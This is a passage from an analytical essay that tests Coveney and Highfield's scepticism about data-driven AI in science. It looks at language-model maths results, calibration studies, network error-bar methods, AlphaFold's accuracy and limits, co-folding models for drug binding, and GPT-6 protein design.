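Problems with definite answers make a fairer test. Coveney and Succi predicted in July 2025 that the gap between loss and real error "would melt away" if language models had to do quantitative science and mathematics. That same month, the best model solved about 5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The share of wrong answers had fallen about fortyfold. With an exponent of 0.1, that reduction would have taken about $10^{16}$ times the resources, more than anyone had.

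Reasoning models and repeated attempts help explain how error can fall so much faster than the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and a reliable checker rejects the wrong answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all fail is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, after ten attempts and about 1% after twenty. Doubling the resources therefore cuts failures roughly tenfold.

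Coveney and Succi partly anticipated this by suggesting that a language model could propose ideas while other components evaluate them, though they thought it highly unlikely that systems built on language models would scale sustainably. Their calculation may still describe what enlarging a model achieves by itself, but it failed within about a year as a forecast of how reliable AI could become in mathematics. Medicine is harder because a doctor often has no quick way to check a proposed diagnosis.

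### Size and calibration

Someone who acts on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. If Coveney and Succi were right that scaling barely improves a language model's uncertainty, larger models should be hardly any better calibrated than small ones.

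Larger models are mostly better at judging whether their answers are right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model of each generation had a lower Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from Google's previous generation. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can have a lower score without being a better judge of its own answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found larger models better calibrated. Its own tests, which varied the wording of questions and answers, showed only a mild and inconsistent improvement with size.

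*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation for the trend, at least in small models. Whatever their size, these models typically stated a confidence between 80% and 100%. The larger ones were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

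Researchers can correct overconfidence after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides a model's internal scores by a constant, and a constant above 1 lowers the model's confidence. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the best constant was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A correction fitted to the science questions would have left the model badly overconfident on the others.

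*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, though reasoning models express more nuanced confidence. Asking a model for its confidence is only one way to measure uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods, and the two that did best overall ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. How well each method worked depended on the task.

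Scaling has therefore improved calibration more than Coveney and Succi's argument suggests. But nobody can yet trust a language model's stated confidence on an unfamiliar kind of question without checking it.

### Error bars for a trained network

Coveney has also tried to solve the problem he describes. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) aim to show that a network can have useful error bars even though its weights mean nothing.

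Training produces one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings would fit the data almost as well. If they all give the same prediction for a new case, that is a reason to trust it. If they disagree, the spread is a measure of uncertainty. A network with a million weights has far too many settings to try, but most changes to the weights hardly affect the fit. Edeling and Coveney look for the few combinations of weights, called directions, that the data constrain most, meaning that the fit worsens fastest along them. They shift the weights by random amounts along these directions, run the network each time, and record the range of predictions.

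The variance of the random shifts along direction $j$ is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ measures how sharply the fit worsens along that direction, and $\sigma_0$ sets how far the weights may move where the data do not constrain them. In the standard calculation, $\beta$ grows with the number of data points, so with plenty of data the shifts along the best-constrained directions become tiny. Edeling and Coveney leave out that growth. They then add directions one at a time until 90% of held-out measurements fall inside the network's 90% ranges.

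On a wavy curve with 50 noisy data points, their version needed two directions and the standard one needed 31. With 1,000 points, theirs still needed two, while the standard version needed 43 and its central prediction got worse. They then trained a network of about a million weights to predict the strength of concrete, using data on 1,030 samples. Their version needed only three directions, whereas the standard version covered only about 60% of the held-out samples even with 50. About 1,000 of the million weights accounted for 95% of the network's sensitivity. This resembles CovidSim, where 19 of 940 inputs dominated, except that nobody can look up what the 1,000 weights stand for.

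The third test, on a language model with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters, went less well. Of 10,000 strings from the original model, 8,692 described valid molecules. That number fell to 6,863 when Edeling and Coveney varied the weights along one direction, and to 4,435 when they varied them along three. Some of the molecules that counted as valid were long and chemically implausible. They treat the test as a study of the model's sensitivity, since its confidence in each character was already reasonable.

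The regression results also need some caution. Edeling and Coveney chose the number of directions on the same held-out data used to report coverage, and for concrete those data had only about 100 samples. The comparison with the standard version may also be unfair. Measurements scatter around the true curve, and statisticians usually allow for this scatter before counting how many fall inside a range, but Edeling and Coveney's formulas take the ranges from the varied weights alone. In the standard version these ranges are meant to narrow as data accumulate, and they will then miss many noisy measurements even if the network has learned the curve perfectly.

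They did not test the method on cases unlike the training data, and there is reason to doubt it would work on them. The method ignores changes to the network's weights that barely affect its predictions for the training cases. But a change that doesn't affect predictions for ordinary concrete could greatly affect the prediction for a mix with an ingredient that wasn't in the training data. The method could then give a narrow range for an unreliable prediction. Highfield writes that the method does not make AI generally trustworthy and has not yet been shown to detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

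Before this work appeared, Coveney and Highfield had dismissed earlier error bars for networks as imprecise and likely to understate the uncertainty. The claim that nobody can bound a network's errors is now hard to defend for cases that resemble its training data, because conformal prediction and Edeling and Coveney's method can both give a usable range. The claim remains strong for unfamiliar cases, but the CovidSim audit gives little reason to trust a mechanistic model's error bars there either.

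The claim that nobody can tell which weights to change is also true, but engineers don't need to adjust weights by hand. If a network's ranges are wide for a certain kind of concrete, they can cast more of it, test it and retrain the network. Coveney and Highfield object that more data are neither necessary nor sufficient. For concrete, a few well-chosen samples might well be sufficient. At the start of an epidemic there may be no time to collect enough data, but a modeller who learns that the latent period is two days shorter than expected knows exactly which number to change.

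## AlphaFold as a test of the argument

AlphaFold looks like the best counterexample to Highfield and Coveney's argument because it succeeded in biology, where they think purely data-driven models are weakest. It is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had spent decades trying to compute those shapes from the forces between atoms, but struggled even with proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold left out nearly all of that physics and predicted the shapes far better.

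### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape can take years, usually by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. Highfield says in *Coronavirus*, a 2020 interview with AlphaFold's lead developer, John Jumper, that biologists then had about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures. The protein-folding problem is to work out the shape from the sequence. A typical chain could take about $10^{300}$ shapes, far too many to try them all.

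AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, begins by searching databases for related sequences from other organisms. Suppose a protein's 20th and 75th amino acids touch when it is folded. A mutation that makes one bulkier may spoil the fit unless the other shrinks, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the first AlphaFold already used these correlated mutations as clues to which amino acids are close together in the folded protein.

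*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network then updates two tables from each other in 48 rounds. One table is for the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network uses attention, a calculation that updates the information about each amino acid by giving more weight to some of the others, depending on the results so far. Some updates involve three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

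In the last stage, the network starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into position. It feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times. It outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

Every two years, competitors in a contest called CASP use proteins' sequences to predict their shapes, which laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's average error was about 1.6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), roughly the width of an atom. Jumper and colleagues report a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, CASP co-founder John Moult said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely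 solved" the problem.

### A glorified look-up table?

AlphaFold has about 100 million parameters. Highfield reminded Jumper of the physicists' joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant, and said it was tempting to call such a network "a glorified look-up table". Jumper replied that AlphaFold might well have more parameters than the whole database of known structures, which "sounds like madness". But he said the network had learned rules general enough to work on novel proteins.

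The evidence favours Jumper. A look-up table would fail on proteins unlike its entries, but AlphaFold has predicted such proteins accurately. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close match in it, and the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. Crystallographers need a rough model of a protein to interpret their X-ray data, and *AlphaFold two years on* lists cases where AlphaFold's prediction worked as that model after every known structure had failed. One of these proteins had a fold that nobody had seen before.

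Accidental correlations have not ruined AlphaFold either. Correlated mutations have a physical cause, and a model that relied on flukes would do badly in a blind contest. AlphaFold improved when trained on AI-generated data, although Coveney and Highfield also warn that such data can make a model's predictions worse. AlphaFold's developers used an early version to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures.

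However, AlphaFold has trouble with proteins that have few known relatives. Its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 adds little. In March 2020 DeepMind published a prediction for ORF3a, a coronavirus protein with few known relatives, and experiments showed errors in it. An improved version did better that August. So the premise about extrapolation holds for AlphaFold, but a lack of evolutionary evidence is a bigger problem for it than a new shape.

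### Geometry, forces and error

Highfield also objected that AlphaFold does not take into account the laws of physics and chemistry that govern how proteins fold. Jumper answered that geometry constrains the network more than physics does. During the last stage, amino acids can drift apart as if no bonds joined them, which lets the network adjust one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. A penalty late in training discourages broken bonds. A conventional physics-based energy formula then removes impossible bond angles from the finished structure, but this does not make the prediction more accurate.

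AlphaFold therefore predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how it folds. A chemist can't use it to calculate what a change in temperature would do to the protein. Its workings are partly visible, though, because Jumper and colleagues trained extra networks to read off a provisional structure after each round. For one protein the right shape appeared almost at once, while for a difficult coronavirus protein, ORF8, the pieces kept rearranging until nearly the end. But the network need not assemble a protein in the same order as a real chain folds.

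Highfield's best objection was that AlphaFold's predictions matched poorly with structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution, as they are in cells. Jumper said that the training structures came mostly from crystals, that the differences between structures in crystals and in cells were mostly small, and that predicting the range of shapes a protein adopts was future work. The large test that his team published the next year left out NMR structures, so it did not settle the matter. A mismatch doesn't show which structure is wrong, since researchers also infer NMR structures from indirect measurements. In 2026 Moult told Randolph that problems of this kind, such as how proteins switch between shapes, "certainly aren't fully solved yet".

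Jumper also told Highfield that AlphaFold gives good estimates of its own errors. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues checked this against X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). For 102 proteins, they compared the predictions with maps of where the electrons are in the crystals, and measured how far individual amino acids were from their published positions. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56, against 0.86 for the published experimental structures. Coveney and Highfield cite the paper as evidence that predictions cannot replace experiments.

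| AlphaFold's confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| For comparison: same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence scores are useful because errors rise steadily as confidence falls. A biologist can look up roughly how far to trust each part of a prediction, even though the model's weights mean nothing. This counts against the premise that nobody can usefully bound such a model's errors, at least for proteins like these.

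But a tenth of the positions that AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence were badly wrong. Most errors were small and a few were enormous, the fat-tailed pattern that Coveney and Succi worry about in language models. Drug designers care especially about the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often touch a drug. About 7% of the side chains checked clearly contradicted the X-ray data, and predictions for functionally important side chains were no more reliable than the rest. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming them by experiment where details matter.

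### Is AlphaFold already Big AI?

Coveney and Highfield could reply that AlphaFold has theory built in, and so supports their case for Big AI. Jumper and colleagues write that they used "a physical and geometric inductive bias". In AlphaFold's last stage, rotating the whole protein cannot change its predicted shape, which is the kind of symmetry Coveney and Highfield want built into models. AlphaFold's use of related sequences also depends on the theory that these sequences descend from common ancestors and that selection removes mutations that spoil the fold. In 2016 Coveney and colleagues complained that evolutionary theory mostly explains events after the fact, but in AlphaFold it helped to make predictions that passed a blind test.

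However, AlphaFold lacks most of what Highfield and Coveney ask of Big AI. None of its weights represents a force or a charge, and it learned to form hydrogen bonds without a formula for them. The physics of how atoms attract and repel one another seems the most relevant theory, but it contributed almost nothing to AlphaFold's accuracy.

AlphaFold is good evidence that scientific knowledge can improve the design of a network, which is Coveney and Highfield's weaker claim. It is also strong evidence against their claim that data-driven models cannot replace theory, because biologists now use such a model for a task they once hoped to do by simulation. Coveney and Highfield can count AlphaFold as Big AI only if they give up the ideal that every parameter should have a physical meaning.

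### Proteins with drugs attached

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, and AlphaFold 2 does not model them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and its rivals Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom predict the protein and the molecule together, which researchers call co-folding. AlphaFold 3 has fewer built-in rules about protein chemistry than its predecessor and relies less on related sequences. On a common benchmark, it placed 93% of molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position when given the binding site. For docking, the physics-based method that tries a molecule in many positions and scores the forces, the figure was about 60%.

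Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether four such models had learned why molecules stick together. They started with a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP. In one test they replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. In another they used bulky phenylalanine, which fills the pocket where the ATP sits. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. All four models still tended to put the ATP in or near its old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. When they made similar changes to 285 protein–drug pairs, more than half of AlphaFold 3's correct placements stayed the same.

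The researchers used physics simulations to check whether the molecules should stay bound. ATP stayed bound 61% of the time in the normal pocket, 42% in the glycine version, and never in the other two. The glycine test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since leaving the ATP in place was a reasonable prediction. In another test, they added chemical groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its grip on a protein. They praised Chai-1 for moving the glucose away after the first addition, but in their own simulation the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time. The tests with filled pockets are much more convincing, though no laboratory experiment confirmed the simulations.

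Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because changing a few amino acids hardly affects which related sequences a database search finds, so the models receive almost the same input as before.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding models on 2,600 structures newer than their training data. The models did well when a structure resembled a training example and poorly when it did not. Docking, when given the correct protein shape, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar structures, so the unfamiliar ones were not physically harder. For familiar structures, copying the molecule's position from the most similar training example was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Highfield's comparison to a look-up table is fair here, although it was wrong about AlphaFold 2. Škrinjar and colleagues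 attribute the difference largely to data. AlphaFold 2 could learn from billions of protein sequences, but there is no comparable evolutionary record of how drugs bind.

They also report a small test of Big AI. A version of Boltz-1 uses physics-inspired formulas to steer its predictions away from impossible arrangements. This fixed most of the overlapping atoms and similar faults, but the model didn't place molecules correctly any more often, and it depended just as much on familiar examples.

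A result from October 2026 is more favorable to co-folding. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested predictions against 489 unpublished structures of molecules bound to one coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules correctly and docking placed 40%. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike those it had trained on, although structures of the same protein with other molecules had been public before its training ended. In all 20 cases where a loop of the protein swings open, it failed to predict the opening but often still placed the molecule correctly. A model that worked from the forces between atoms would be unlikely to get the molecule right while getting the loop wrong.

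A drug hunter usually has a different task, picking the few molecules that bind from the many that don't. Kim and colleagues used molecules that had been selected by docking for three other proteins and then tested in laboratories. The table shows how often each method scored a binding molecule above a non-binding one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Protein | Docking | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted potency |
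|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 77% | 61% | 68% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 71% | 46% | 71% |

Docking had an advantage because it had chosen the molecules. But this physics-based method is also about 10,000 times faster than co-folding. Kim and colleagues found that the two methods make partly different mistakes, and they suggest using docking to find new molecules and co-folding to improve them. This supports the claim that theory and machine learning work better together, though Coveney and Highfield mean much more by Big AI than running two programs side by side.

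### New proteins and new drugs

Designing a protein that does not exist in nature should be harder for a model that only fits existing data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabitilies* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do this using reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind five human proteins. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs (about 11%) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. GPT-6 also redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound.

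Unlike AlphaFold, GPT-6 doesn't have the geometry of proteins built into it, so a general-purpose model can apparently do some of this work without a specialised design. But specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for the 322 designs and selected which ones to test. GPT-6's training data presumably also included a good deal of biochemistry. For one target, GPT-6 first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote code to explore shapes that would allow that interaction. This is closer to using a theory than to fitting a curve, and Coveney and Highfield's premises about fitted curves don't clearly apply to it.

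Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a protein that binds is still far from a working drug. Coveney and Highfield make a similar complaint about AI in chemistry generally, noting that critics found some of the 2.2 million new crystals announced by Google DeepMind fantastical or unworkable. They accept that AI has cut months, and in some cases up to a year, from the search for drugs, but wrote that no molecule discovered by AI had yet won full regulatory approval.

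A lack of approvals would be weak evidence against the methods. Drugs commonly take ten years or more to develop, so a molecule found with the help of AlphaFold 2 would hardly have had time to finish its trials. Coveney and Highfield also point to the troubles of the drug company BenevolentAI, but such a company can fail because it picked the wrong disease or ran out of money. Jumper told Highfield in 2020 that much of the difficulty lies in deciding which of at least 20,000 human proteins to target, and knowing their shapes does not settle that.

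In the loop that Coveney and his colleagues use to design drugs, a program called REINVENT generates the molecules, and simulations judge them by estimating the binding free energy,

$$\Delta G = RT \ln K_d ,$$

where $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ is the temperature, and $K_d$ is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein has drug attached. A lower $K_d$ means tighter binding. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in $\Delta G$ makes the estimate of $K_d$ wrong by a factor of ten, so the simulations have to be accurate to be of use.

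In this arrangement, nobody has to understand the generator's weights, because a separate simulation checks each proposed molecule. But the results are only as reliable as that simulation, and a generator that searches for high scores will also find molecules whose simulated scores are too high. Chemists therefore still have to make and test the best candidates.

A learned model could also do the judging. Kim and colleagues had Boltz-2 predict the potency of 202 molecules that bind the coronavirus protein. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 15. Correcting them with measured potencies reduced this to about 3.5, but guessing the average potency for every molecule would have been off by a factor of only about 5. They did not run simulations like Coveney's on the same molecules, so their results do not show which method would judge better.
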